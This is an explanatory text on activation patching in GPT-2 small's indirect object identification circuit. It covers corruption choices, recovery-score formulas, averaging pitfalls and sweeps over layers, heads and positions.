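Wang and colleagues used a set of such comparisons to measure the two signals that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The *token signal* makes the name movers attend less to "John" at any position, and the *position signal* makes them attend less to position 2, regardless of which name is there. Ordinary IOI sentences can't separate the two because both signals reduce attention to the same name.

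The experiment patched the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads at once. Wang and colleagues ran the model on ordinary IOI sentences, overwrote those four outputs with values from altered sentences, and let the rest of the run proceed. The altered sentences came from three transformations:

- replacing each name with a random one while keeping the repetition, which makes the token signal irrelevant and leaves the position signal intact;
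- exchanging IO and S1, which inverts the position signal and leaves the token signal intact;
- replacing S2 with the IO name, which inverts both.

Combining them gives three states of the token signal (original, random, inverted) and two of the position signal (original, inverted), and so six datasets. To summarise the results, Wang and colleagues coded each signal as a number. *Position* is 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and *token* is 1 when original, 0 when random and −1 when inverted. They then approximated the logit difference as

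*logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token*

The table below compares this formula with all six measurements. The names illustrate each dataset using the shops sentence, but each measurement is an average over many sentences.

| Names in the altered sentence | Position | Token | Measured | Fitted | Fitted − measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 | −0.25 |
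| Alice, Bob, Alice | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 | −0.14 |
| Mary, John, Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 | −0.45 |
| Mary, John, John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 | −0.33 |
| Bob, Alice, Alice | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 | −0.35 |
| John, Mary, Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 | −0.14 |

The position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. When the token signal carries a random name but the position signal is correct, the logit difference falls from 3.55 to 2.45. When the name is right but the position is wrong, the model prefers the wrong answer. When both signals are wrong, the logit difference falls to −3.16, and the name movers attend to S1 and copy it. Changing four heads at one position is enough to reverse the model's choice while everything else in the run still comes from the original sentence.

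The two effects are also nearly additive. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on the state of the token signal. If the name movers responded only when both signals agreed, these three numbers would be far apart.

Wang and colleagues give the mean error as 7% of the baseline, though the rounded figures in the table give nearer 8%. The errors are small but systematic, as the formula is too low in all six cases. Adding a constant of 0.28, with the two coefficients unchanged, cuts the mean error from 0.28 to 0.10. A likely reason for the underestimate is that some information about the right answer reaches the output without passing through the S-inhibition heads. This information comes from the unaltered sentence in all six cases, so it would always favour the IO name.

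The position signal seems to encode how far S1 is from S2, not S1's absolute position in the text. When Wang and colleagues patched from sentences with longer openings, which moved all the names later but kept S1 and S2 the same distance apart, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They did not work out how the model represents either signal.

The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads, which pass on where the repeated name appeared but almost nothing about which name it was. Patching these heads from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

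A corrupted prompt that exchanges the names throughout, or replaces them while keeping the repetition, leaves the position signal unchanged. The duplicate token and induction heads would then look nearly irrelevant, although they are the source of the stronger signal. Swapping S2 inverts both signals, so it reveals the effect of these heads, but it can't separate one signal from the other. By the formula, position accounts for 70% of the change the swap causes (4.62 out of 6.60). Someone who used only S2 swaps could easily conclude that the S-inhibition heads pass the identity of the name to avoid to the name movers, when most of their effect comes from passing on its position.

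### Random noise instead of another name

An experimenter can also corrupt a prompt without writing a second one, by adding Gaussian noise to the embedding of a key token. The embedding is the vector that represents the token when it enters the model, and the noise consists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to study how language models recall facts. In their IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda added noise to the embedding of S2, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings.

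Adding noise to S2's embedding is easy and doesn't require a matching name. But the resulting embedding is unlike that of any name, and the model was not trained on such inputs. Noise might therefore remove the information about S2 and also break the mechanism that would have used it. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this by comparing noise with swapped prompts.

On clean prompts, the name mover heads placed 0.58 of their attention on IO. On swapped prompts, the pattern was the same with the two names' roles exchanged, as expected for an ordinary sentence. Adding noise reduced their attention to IO to 0.26, with 0.21 going to S1.

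This split alone is weak evidence of damage. A model without information about which name is repeated has no basis for favouring IO, and a harmless third name at S2 might also divide the name movers' attention. A better test is to restore the missing information and check whether the mechanism works again.

Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads in each kind of corrupted run. On a scale where the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run 1, this raised the score to 1.04 with swapped prompts, a full recovery, but only to 0.49 with noise. The name movers received the same clean signals in both cases, but their attention returned nearly to normal only with swapped prompts. If noise had only hidden the repeated name, restoring the heads that carry this information should have worked about as well as it did with swapped prompts. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise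 also reaches the name movers by other routes.

Further evidence comes from head 0.10, a fuzzy duplicate token head that attends from S2 to S1 on clean prompts and helps the model. Noise removes most of that attention, and patching the head then appears to harm performance. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but the restoration test in particular is a good reason to prefer real names on this task.

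The effect of noise varies between experiments, so an experimenter can't correct for it by assuming that it always exaggerates. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as those from replacing the subject with another one. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement produced peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

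Noise is still defensible when no suitable replacement exists. The key word may span several tokens, with no comparable word of the same length, or it may have no natural counterpart. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback in such cases. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that slightly less noise than the original level can leave the model able to give the right answer. Trying several levels would show whether a result depends on the amount of noise. A noisy prompt also has no right answer of its own, so the experimenter has to take the wrong name for the logit difference from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda used the matching swapped prompt. These difficulties are avoidable on IOI because there are plenty of interchangeable names.

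### Making the prompts line up

Each name should be a single token, because the logit difference compares one logit per name. A longer name also shifts every token after it. If the name at position 2 were two tokens in the corrupted prompt, S2 would move from position 10 to position 11, and a patch at position 10 would overwrite the activations of a comma with those of "John".

GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so "John" at the start of a text is a different token from "John" later on. A sentence that opens with the subject's name would therefore not repeat a token at S2, and the repetition would be harder for the model to detect. None of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates begins with a name. They also limited their places and objects to single tokens. A name that is one token in GPT-2 small may be several in another model. Mueller and colleagues checked that every name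 in their 40,000 IOI sentences was one token in each of the models they tested.

All the prompts in a batch should have the same length, so that END falls at the same position. Filler words can lengthen a short prompt, and padding on the left can align the last tokens of prompts with different lengths. Patching by position also requires the names to be the same distance from the end, which padding doesn't ensure. The safest approach is to build each corrupted prompt from its clean partner by changing only the names. In the TransformerLens notebook, the places and gifts vary between sentences but stay the same in the clean and corrupted versions of each sentence.

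The order of the names should also be balanced. The notebook's pairs cancel the model's bias towards particular names, but John comes before Mary in both versions of the shops sentence. Adding the opposite order, as Wang and colleagues did for every template, separates a bias towards a name from a bias towards a position.

With two names and both orders, one sentence gives four prompts:

- John, Mary, John
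- John, Mary, Mary
- Mary, John, John
- Mary, John, Mary

For each of the four prompts, the other three are its swapped, exchanged and fully exchanged versions. A balanced set therefore already contains three of the seven corruptions, including the two that together separate position from identity.

Three independent draws from a list of 100 names contain a repeat about 3% of the time, so random names for an ABC prompt should be checked for duplicates. The new names should also exclude the clean prompt's two names, or one of the measured logits may belong to a name that still appears in the corrupted prompt.

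The model should also be able to do the task on corrupted prompts that have a right answer. If GPT-2 small failed on a swapped prompt, the two runs would differ both in which name the mechanism chose and in whether it worked. The number of prompts also matters, because odd features of one sentence can look like features of the mechanism. Nanda considers the notebook's eight prompts too few for anything beyond a first look. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs.

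## Turning logit differences into recovery scores

Suppose an experimenter patches one head and the logit difference comes out at 0.71. Whether that is a large effect depends on where the corrupted run started and how far it was from the clean one. The recovery score takes both into account:

*recovery score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Each term is a logit difference averaged over the same prompts. The numerator is the increase from patching the corrupted run, and the denominator is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

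A score of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means that it restored the clean value. A negative score means that the patch lowered the logit difference below its corrupted value. A score above 1 means that the logit difference favors the IO name more strongly than in the clean run. The TransformerLens notebook uses this formula, and Zhang and Nanda apply it to all their logit differences.

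On the notebook's swapped prompts the clean average is 3.55 and the corrupted average is −3.55, so the gap is 7.10. A patched value of 0.71 then gives

*(0.71 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 4.26 / 7.10 = 0.60*

A score of 0.60 means that patching closed 60% of the gap in logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs, but the odds in favour of the right name are only 2 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 in the clean run. On average, the two names have equal logits at a score of 0.5, and the wrong name has the higher logit below that.

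A score of exactly 0.5 corresponds to an average logit difference of zero, where the model favors neither name. This is because the notebook's corrupted prompts are the same eight sentences with the partners in each pair swapped, so the average corrupted logit difference is the average clean one with its sign reversed. For a single prompt, the logit difference can reach zero at another score. When "Dan" is the answer, the clean logit difference is 1.72 and the corrupted one is −5.28, so it reaches zero at a score of 0.75. When "Sid" is the answer, it reaches zero at 0.25.

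Scores below 0 or above 1 are not necessarily errors. A negative name mover should score below 0, and it can also cause another patch to score above 1. For example, a patch can overshoot the clean value if it restores the helpful heads but leaves head 10.7, which works against "John", in its corrupted state.

Whether a score above 1 counts as success depends on the purpose. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues, who score whole circuits with a formula of the same form, report two summaries. In the first, better performance always raises the score, even above 1. The second measures the distance from 1 in either direction, because a circuit that outperforms the model has left out something the model does.

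### The scale changes with the corrupted prompt

Within one experiment, the division doesn't change the ranking of heads, because every head has the same two baselines. Comparing scores from two kinds of corruption is riskier, because the same score can represent different changes in logit difference.

A patch that raises the logit difference by 1.42 scores 1.42 / 7.10 = 0.20 on the swapped prompts. An ABC prompt contains neither John nor Mary, so its baseline should be near 0. If it is exactly 0, the gap is only 3.55 and the same rise scores 0.40, so the patched head would seem twice as important.

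The baseline of 0 is an assumption here. It holds exactly if both versions of the shops sentence share a single ABC prompt, because the logit difference on that prompt is "Mary" minus "John" for one version and "John" minus "Mary" for the other, so the two cancel. If the names are drawn separately, the average should be small, but the experimenter has to measure it.

| Score | Logit difference, swapped prompts | Odds for the IO name | Logit difference, ABC prompts (baseline assumed 0) | Odds for the IO name |
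|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.55 | 1 to 35 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.25 | −1.78 | 1 to 6 | 0.89 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1.78 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.78 | 6 to 1 | 2.66 | 14 to 1 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 35 to 1 | 3.55 | 35 to 1 |

Anyone comparing corruptions should therefore report the raw change in logits and both baselines next to the scores, so that readers can compute the score on any of the scales.

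A score of 1 means the same thing on both scales, since both use the same clean run. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, the patch scored 1.04 with swapped prompts and 0.49 with noise. These scores have different denominators, so we cannot conclude that the patch moved the output about twice as far with swapped prompts. But the patch did bring the model back to its clean level with swapped prompts and not with noise, and their argument depends only on this.

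Some published scores subtract no baseline. When Wang and colleagues tested their full circuit, they divided its logit difference by the model's, so a score of 0 always means that the circuit favours neither name. Mueller and colleagues subtract the logit difference of a model with every component ablated, meaning overwritten with a replacement value. If a circuit has a logit difference of 0 and the fully ablated model has one of −3.55, the circuit scores 0 by the first method and 0.5 by the second. Mueller and colleagues remark that metrics for circuits are still largely unstandardised, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its formula.

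### The noising version

Noising starts from the clean run, so its score measures the change from the clean value:

*noising score = (patched − clean) / (clean − corrupted)*

Here 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and −1 means the patch lowered it to its value in the corrupted run. If a patch lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.13, the score is −1.42 / 7.10 = −0.20. A positive score means the corrupted activation raised the logit difference, as may happen when the patch is applied to a negative name mover.

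The noising score is the recovery score minus 1, so an experimenter who uses the recovery formula for both directions would record a noising score of −0.20 as 0.80. A value of 0.80 marks an extremely important head on a denoising heatmap but a fairly minor one on a noising heatmap, so a heatmap's caption has to state which formula it uses.

Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of −3.16 after inverting both S-inhibition signals. Swapped prompts are ordinary IOI sentences with the answer reversed, so −3.55 is a fair estimate of the corrupted baseline. The score is then −6.71 / 7.10, or about −0.95, which means that patching the four S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference nearly as much as changing the prompt does.

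### Why the scores need not add up to 1

The scores of all the components usually don't add up to 1, so a score of 0.20 usually doesn't mean that a component accounts for a fifth of the behaviour.

One reason is that the same information passes through several components in turn and is counted in each one's score. With swapped prompts, S2 is the only token that differs, so overwriting the residual stream at position 10 before the first layer turns the whole run into the clean run and gives a score of exactly 1. The TransformerLens notebook shows that the information has moved to END after layers 7 and 8, and that patching the stream there restores performance almost completely. The two scores add up to nearly 2 because they count the same information at two stages. The scores of an induction head and an S-inhibition head that reads its output overlap in the same way, on a smaller scale.

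Components that work in parallel raise a different problem. Later layers respond to them nonlinearly, so two heads may each have little effect when patched alone but a large effect when patched together. Zhang and Nanda measured this kind of effect on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. They patched the MLPs of several neighbouring layers at once, then one at a time, and added up the individual effects. The joint patch gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

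Those three figures come from noisy prompts with probability as the metric, and probability is far from linear. But the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across the metrics and corruptions they tried. They suggest that patching a whole window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or that the layers may together carry out a computation that none can do alone. They advise starting with single layers and attributing any joint result to the window as a whole.

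Overwriting the stream at all 15 positions of one layer reproduces the clean run, for a score of 1. If everything after that layer were linear, the 15 separate scores would also sum to 1. (Attribution patching, Nanda's fast approximation, relies on a similar assumption of local linearity to estimate every patch from a few runs.) So summing the scores across one layer of a residual-stream heatmap is a quick check on whether the positions interact. A total far from 1 means they do, though a total near 1 could also come from interactions that cancel.

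Individual scores can also be a poor guide to which components belong together in a circuit. Mueller and colleagues built circuits by patching one connection at a time and keeping those with the largest effects. On IOI, this gave the best circuit of any method for GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02 from the full model's behaviour. For Qwen-2.5, a newer model with half a billion parameters, the distance was 0.49, while circuits built from gradient-based estimates of the same effects had distances between 0.01 and 0.19. They suggest that part of the gap may be due to using fewer examples for the exact patching, which is slow. They also suggest that the connections' separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections change at once.

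To find out how much two heads contribute together, the experimenter has to patch both in the same run.

### Averaging over prompts

With multiple prompts, one can get a single score by averaging the logit differences and then dividing, or by computing a score for each prompt and then averaging the scores. The TransformerLens notebook averages the logit differences first. An invented example shows why this is usually safer.

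| Prompt | Clean | Corrupted | Gap | Patched | Rise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | −4.0 | 8.0 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| B | 3.0 | −3.0 | 6.0 | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 8.00 |

The ratio of the averages is 3.6 / 14.1, or 0.26. The average of the ratios is 2.80, which isn't close to any of the three prompts' scores. On prompt C, corruption changed the logit difference by only 0.1, so a rise of 0.8 gave a score of 8 and pulled the average up. If the clean and corrupted values for C were swapped and the rise were still 0.8, its score would be −8 and the average of the ratios would be −2.53, but the ratio of the averages would still be 0.26.

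Averaging first is the same as weighting each prompt's score by its gap. Prompt C gets less than 1% of the weight, which seems right because the experiment hardly worked on that prompt.

This happens with real IOI sentences too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested Wang and colleagues' circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages over ABC prompts. The original figure of 87% came from averaging the logit differences before dividing. Dividing separately for each prompt gave substantially higher percentages, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

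The likely cause is the missing baseline. The denominator for each prompt is the model's logit difference. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit on 0.7% of IOI sentences, so there must be others on which the right name's logit is only slightly higher. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%.

Subtracting a swapped baseline removes much of this danger. The model's bias towards a name is about the same in both runs, so it largely cancels in the gap between them. In the notebook, the clean logit differences run from 1.72 to 5.77, but the gaps for the four pairs of names are 6.5, 6.5, 7.0 and 8.4. With denominators this similar, it hardly matters whether one averages before or after dividing.

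Averaging first hides how much the prompts differ. In Miller and colleagues' retest, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can average well by overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others, and they argue that researchers should look at the worst cases as well as the mean. The score was also consistently higher for sentences that mention the subject first, as the shops sentence does, and it rose with the number of ABC sentences in the average. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the whole procedure precisely whenever reporting such a score. For a patching experiment, a plot of each prompt's rise in raw logits shows the spread without dividing by anything.

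Small denominators can distort other metrics as well. Zhang and Nanda came across a case while patching MLP layers in GPT-J on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Besides their usual metrics they tried one from earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues, which measures relative changes in probability:

*½ × [(patched p(r) − corrupted p(r)) / corrupted p(r) + (corrupted p(r′) − patched p(r′)) / patched p(r′)]*

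Here *r* is the answer to the clean problem and *r′* is the answer to the corrupted one. When the corruption replaced the two operands with other numbers, this metric showed an extremely sharp peak. Zhang and Nanda attributed the peak to the first fraction, which was usually much larger than the second because the corrupted run gave the clean answer a tiny probability. Dividing by that probability magnified the differences between layers. If a patch raises the clean answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the first fraction is 99, although the model still gives that answer a probability of only 1%.

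Noise left the right answer with a higher probability, and the inflation was much smaller. The recovery score behaves differently because it divides by the distance between two baselines. That distance grows when a corruption drives the clean answer further down, whereas the denominator of a relative probability shrinks.

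## The sweep from residual stream to layers, heads and positions

A sweep repeats the patched run once for every activation of one type and collects the recovery scores in a grid, usually plotted as a heatmap. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse activations, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and then moving to finer ones. Testing every head at every position of the shops sentence takes 2,160 runs, and a coarse sweep shows beforehand that most of those runs would test places where nothing relevant happens.

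The TransformerLens notebook denoises swapped prompts, in which only the S2 token differs. It runs all eight prompts as one batch in each forward pass.

| Stage | Activation patched | Grid | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The stream entering a layer, at one position | 12 layers × 15 positions | 180 |
| Attention layers | The summed output of a layer's 12 heads, at one position | 12 layers × 15 positions | 180 |
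| MLP layers | The output of a layer's MLP, at one position | 12 layers × 15 positions | 180 |
| Heads | One head's output, at all positions | 12 layers × 12 heads | 144 |
| Heads by position | One head's output, at one position | 12 layers × 15 positions × 12 heads | 2,160 |
| Values | One head's value vectors, at all positions | 12 layers × 12 heads | 144 |
| Patterns | One head's attention weights, at all positions | 12 layers × 12 heads | 144 |

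The notebook runs every stage except heads by position, for a total of 972 passes plus two for the baselines. This takes little compute on a model this small. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, recovered the main heads of the circuit in about seven minutes on a CPU.

### The residual stream

```
save all activations from the clean run
for layer in 0 to 11:
    for position in 0 to 14:
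        run the corrupted prompts; on entering this layer,
            set stream[position] to its clean value
        grid[layer, position] = recovery score
```

The high scores in the notebook's heatmap are at S2 in the early layers and at END in the late layers, switching around layers 7 and 8.

Each row holds scores for the stream *entering* a layer, before that layer's attention and MLP have added anything. This matters for reading the transition. Two of the four S-inhibition heads are in layer 7 and two in layer 8, so the rows should look as follows:

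- **Row 7.** None of the four heads has run. A patch at S2 gives all of them clean information to copy, and a patch at END does little.
- **Row 8.** Heads 7.3 and 7.9 have already copied corrupted information to END. A patch at S2 corrects only what 8.6 and 8.10 are about to copy, and a patch at END corrects only what 7.3 and 7.9 have copied. Neither should restore everything.
- **Row 9.** All four heads have run. END now has what the name movers need, and later layers take little more from S2.

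*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the same sequence of layers in GPT-2 small. It tests at S2 for the position of the repeated name after layer 6, when the model has collected this information there but later heads have not yet moved it. It tests for the same information at END after layer 8.

A high score at S2 in row 5 supports the claim that the clean vector at S2 is enough to restore the preference for "Mary" in an otherwise corrupted run. But the rest of the run still contributes a good deal. Both prompts have John at position 2 and Mary at position 4, so the name movers will find "Mary" at position 4 once something directs them there. The clean vector at END in row 9 therefore doesn't need to contain "Mary", and it can't contain much of a preference for her, because the logit lens shows that nearly all of the preference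 comes from the attention heads of layer 9. The patch there mostly restores information about where to attend.

Other positions can still carry information about the answer when one position scores near 1. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) identified small sets of directions at S2 and END that carry the answer in six models, including GPT-2 small. It then removed these directions and measured how well the models still separated the two answers, using AUC (0.5 is chance). In GPT-2 small, removing the S2 directions alone lowered the AUC to 0.52, while removing the END directions alone left it at 0.83. In the five other models, the AUC was at least 0.72 after removing either set alone and at most 0.55 after removing both. The same two positions matter in all six models, but most of the models can still separate the answers better than chance when they lose the directions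 at only one position.

### Scores that are known in advance

Much of the residual-stream grid is predictable without running anything, which makes it a good test of the code.

Positions 0 to 9 score 0 at every layer because they come before the first altered token. Their activations are the same in both runs, so patching them changes nothing.

Patching the residual stream at S2 at the input to layer 0 gives a score of 1. Only the S2 vector differs between the clean and corrupted runs at that point, so replacing it reproduces the clean run.

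Positions 11 to 14 score 0 at the input to layer 0 because their tokens are the same in both prompts and no head has yet moved any information to them from S2.

That fixes 120 + 1 + 4 = 125 of the 180 cells. An experimenter can learn something only from the other 55, which cover five positions in layers 1 to 11. An experimenter can also add a thirteenth row for the stream leaving layer 11, but its values are already known. END scores 1 and every other position scores 0, because the logits at END depend only on the stream at that position.

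Several of these checks fail for an ABC prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the shops, Carol gave the bag to".

| Patch | Swapped prompt | ABC prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positions 0 and 1, any layer | 0 | 0 |
| Positions 2 and 4, layer 0 | 0 | Not fixed |
| Positions 3 and 5 to 9, layer 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positions 2 to 9, layers 1 to 11 | 0 | Not fixed |
| S2, layer 0 | 1 | Not fixed |
| Positions 11 to 14, layer 0 | 0 | 0 |
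| Positions 2, 4 and 10 together, layer 0 | 1 | 1 |
| END, after layer 11 | 1 | 1 |

The first altered token is now at position 2, so every position from there on can differ after layer 0. Restoring "John" at S2 gives "When Alice and Bob went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which is not the clean prompt, so the score need not be 1. Only 34 cells of the grid remain predictable. Any corruption that alters the first clause has this effect. Munigety ran the same 12 × 15 sweep on pairs that differed in both names, and scores at the IO name's position were positive throughout the network.

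A wrong value in a predictable cell usually points to a particular mistake. Without the start-of-text marker, for example, every token moves one place to the left and the score of 1 appears at position 9. If the clean and corrupted batches list the sentences in different orders, the names at positions 2 and 4 no longer match, and columns that should be blank fill up. A score at S2 in the first row that is close to 1 but not equal to it suggests that the code patches the stream after layer 0 instead of before it. (Differences in the last decimal places are only rounding.)

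Ten of the 13 positions other than S2 and END score 0 by construction, so their blank cells in the heatmap are not evidence that layers essentially don't matter there. The evidence for the notebook's description of the result as extremely localised comes from the other three, positions 11 to 13 ("gave", "the" and "bag"). GPT-2 small could have passed the information along through these words but doesn't, which Nanda considers one of the interesting parts of the result.

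### Attention layers and MLP layers

The residual stream is a running total, so a sweep over it shows where the information is but not which layer put it there. At END, both runs start from the same embedding of "to". The gap between them at the input to a later layer is therefore

*clean stream − corrupted stream = sum over earlier layers of (change in attention output + change in MLP output)*

The next two grids test the terms of this sum one at a time.

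```
for kind in (attention output, MLP output):
    for each layer and position:
        run the corrupted prompts with kind[layer, position]
            set to its clean value
        grid[kind, layer, position] = recovery score
```

Columns 0 to 9 must again be zero. The S2 entry in the first row no longer has to be 1, because the patch keeps the embedding of "Mary" and changes only what layer 0 adds to it.

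In the TransformerLens notebook, patching attention layer outputs has an effect at S2 in early layers and at END in later ones, as patching the residual stream does. Layers 7 and 8 matter considerably at END. Direct logit attribution had assigned them little importance because their output there acts through other heads. Layer 9 has a positive effect but layers 10 and 11 do not, which is consistent with layers 10 and 11 each containing a negative name mover head.

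Heimersheim and Nanda warn against reading a high score for layer 9 as evidence that the model computes the answer there. The patched activation comes from a clean run, so it also carries the results of layers 0 to 8. The patch can therefore restore the behaviour even though the duplicate token heads and the S-inhibition heads still produce corrupted outputs in the patched run. A high score shows that the layer's output contains the information the rest of the model needs, but the layer may have contributed only the last step.

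The MLP grid is mostly blank, with one large exception at S2 in layer 0.

### The first MLP

In the notebook, Nanda considers the effect of the first MLP misleading and thinks it reflects a general fact about GPT-2 small. His best guess is that the first MLP extends the embedding, so later layers mostly read a token's identity from this MLP's output instead of from the original token embedding. The clean and corrupted prompts have different tokens only at S2, so the MLP's output also differs most there.

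In the patched run, the stream at S2 leaving layer 0 is

*embedding of "Mary" + corrupted attention output + MLP output for "John"*

If later layers identify the token from the last term, they will treat position 10 as "John". The patch then has nearly the same effect as editing the prompt, and it would have a similar effect on any task in which the experimenter changed a word.

There is good evidence for this view from ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, subtracted the token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP added its output. The model's average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers can hardly depend on the original embedding. In a study of numerals, number words and months, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) also found the first MLP highly important and suggested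 that it may act as a further embedding.

Why the model works this way is less clear. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. Nanda suspects that the first MLP helps the model get around this constraint, but he describes his evidence as only suggestive.

This doesn't quite rule out a role specific to IOI. The first MLP reads the stream after the attention heads of layer 0 have written to it, and two of these, 0.1 and 0.10, are duplicate token heads. Its clean output at S2 could therefore contain some information about the repetition as well as the identity of "John". McDougall and colleagues switch off attention when they compute their "effective embedding", so it depends only on the token. If patching the MLP's output for "John", computed this way, into S2 gave about the same score, the effect would come from the token's identity.

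### The 144 heads

```
for layer in 0 to 11:
    for head in 0 to 11:
        run the corrupted prompts with z[layer, head] set to
            its clean value at every position
        grid[layer, head] = recovery score
```

Here *z* is the head's attention-weighted average of value vectors, before the output weights map it to a 768-dimensional vector in the residual stream. Patching all positions at once keeps the grid at 144 cells. This loses little information because each head in the circuit acts mainly at one position.

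The TransformerLens notebook ends up with ten heads in three groups:

- early heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9;
- middle heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10;
- late heads 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10.

All ten belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found with much more work. They include all four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers. Of the other 16 heads in the circuit, the two previous token heads could not have appeared because they act before S2, and the eight backup name movers do little while the name movers are working. The remaining six might have appeared but didn't: name movers 9.6 and 10.0, duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10, and induction heads 5.8 and 5.9. A short list of the largest effects is therefore useful for identifying heads in the circuit, but not for ruling heads out.

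#### Heads that matter without writing to the logits

Seven of the ten heads, the early and middle ones, add little to the logit difference directly. They score highly because patching also measures their indirect effect through later heads.

A head's total effect can also be smaller than its direct one. Head 9.9 directly adds 2.99 to the average clean logit difference, so with the partners exchanged it must contribute −2.99 on average in the corrupted runs. Swapping one output for the other adds 5.98, and if nothing later reacted, the recovery score would be about

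*5.98 / 7.10 = 0.84*

The notebook plots the head scores on axes that stop at 0.5, so the actual value is presumably well below this.

One reason is head 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues found mainly detects when the model is about to repeat a word from the context in ordinary text, and lowers that word's logit. On IOI, it attends to the IO name largely because of what heads 9.6 and 9.9 have written at END. When a patch makes 9.9 promote "Mary", head 10.7 also attends more to "Mary" and cancels part of the gain.

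When the notebook instead sets the output of head 9.9 at END to zero, the logit difference falls only from 3.55 to 2.92. Subtracting the head's direct contribution would give 0.57. The drop is smaller because head 10.7 becomes less negative by about 1 and backup head 10.10 adds about 0.8.

#### What the heads attend to

A high score doesn't reveal what a head does, so the notebook next looks at attention patterns. For most of the ten heads these simply fit the roles in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The odd cases are 5.5 and 6.9, which attend from S2 to the word after the name's first mention, as induction heads would. To check, the notebook runs the model on 100 random tokens repeated once and measures how much each head attends from a token's second copy to the token after its first copy. (The text of the notebook once names these heads as 5.0 and 6.9, but the code plots 5.5 and 6.9.)

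### Heads at single positions

```
for each layer, position and head:
    run the corrupted prompts with z[layer, head] set to
        its clean value at this position only
    grid[layer, position, head] = recovery score
```

The notebook skips this stage and infers the positions from the layer grids and attention patterns. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.patching*, the documentation of the library's patching tools, includes a ready-made function for this stage that returns all 2,160 scores. On swapped prompts, 1,440 of them are zero by construction because they cover positions 0 to 9. Running only positions 10 to 14 takes 720 passes, and running only the ten heads that already stood out at those positions takes 50.

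If a head acts at one position, its score there should equal its score over all positions, and its scores at other positions should be near zero. The early heads should keep their scores at S2, and the middle and late heads should keep theirs at END. A head with sizeable scores at two positions would need a more complicated description than it has in the circuit.

Attribution patching estimates every cell from two forward passes and one backward pass, instead of running a separate patched pass for each cell. Nanda compared these estimates with real patches on IOI and found them good for head outputs, including by position, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP. He attributes the bad estimates to the size of the change, since those two patches replace a large part of the stream and a linear approximation works best for small changes.

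Some studies patch only positions chosen in advance. Munigety patched all 144 heads at END alone. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 scored highest and 10.7 scored strongly negative, but patching only at END can't detect the heads that act at S2.

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) allows four positions, END, IO, S1 and S2, which gives 576 candidates. It finds these positions separately in each prompt of a pair, so "IO" can be position 4 in one prompt and position 2 in the other. Copying between these two positions changes the activation even when the first clauses are identical, so the rule that everything before S2 scores 0 holds only for patches between matching positions.

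### Attention pattern against values

A head's output depends on where it attends and on what it copies from there. At a given position,

*z = Σ a·v*

where the sum runs over that position and all earlier ones, *a* is the attention weight on a position and *v* is the value vector there. Patching the output replaces both. Two further sweeps replace one at a time.

```
for part in (values, attention pattern):
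    for each layer and head:
        run the corrupted prompts with part[layer, head] set to
            its clean value at every position
        grid[part, layer, head] = recovery score
```

Let *a* and *v* be the corrupted weights and values, and let Δ stand for clean minus corrupted. Then

*change in z = Σ a·Δv + Σ Δa·v + Σ Δa·Δv*

The value patch produces the first sum and the pattern patch the second. The third appears only when both change at once.

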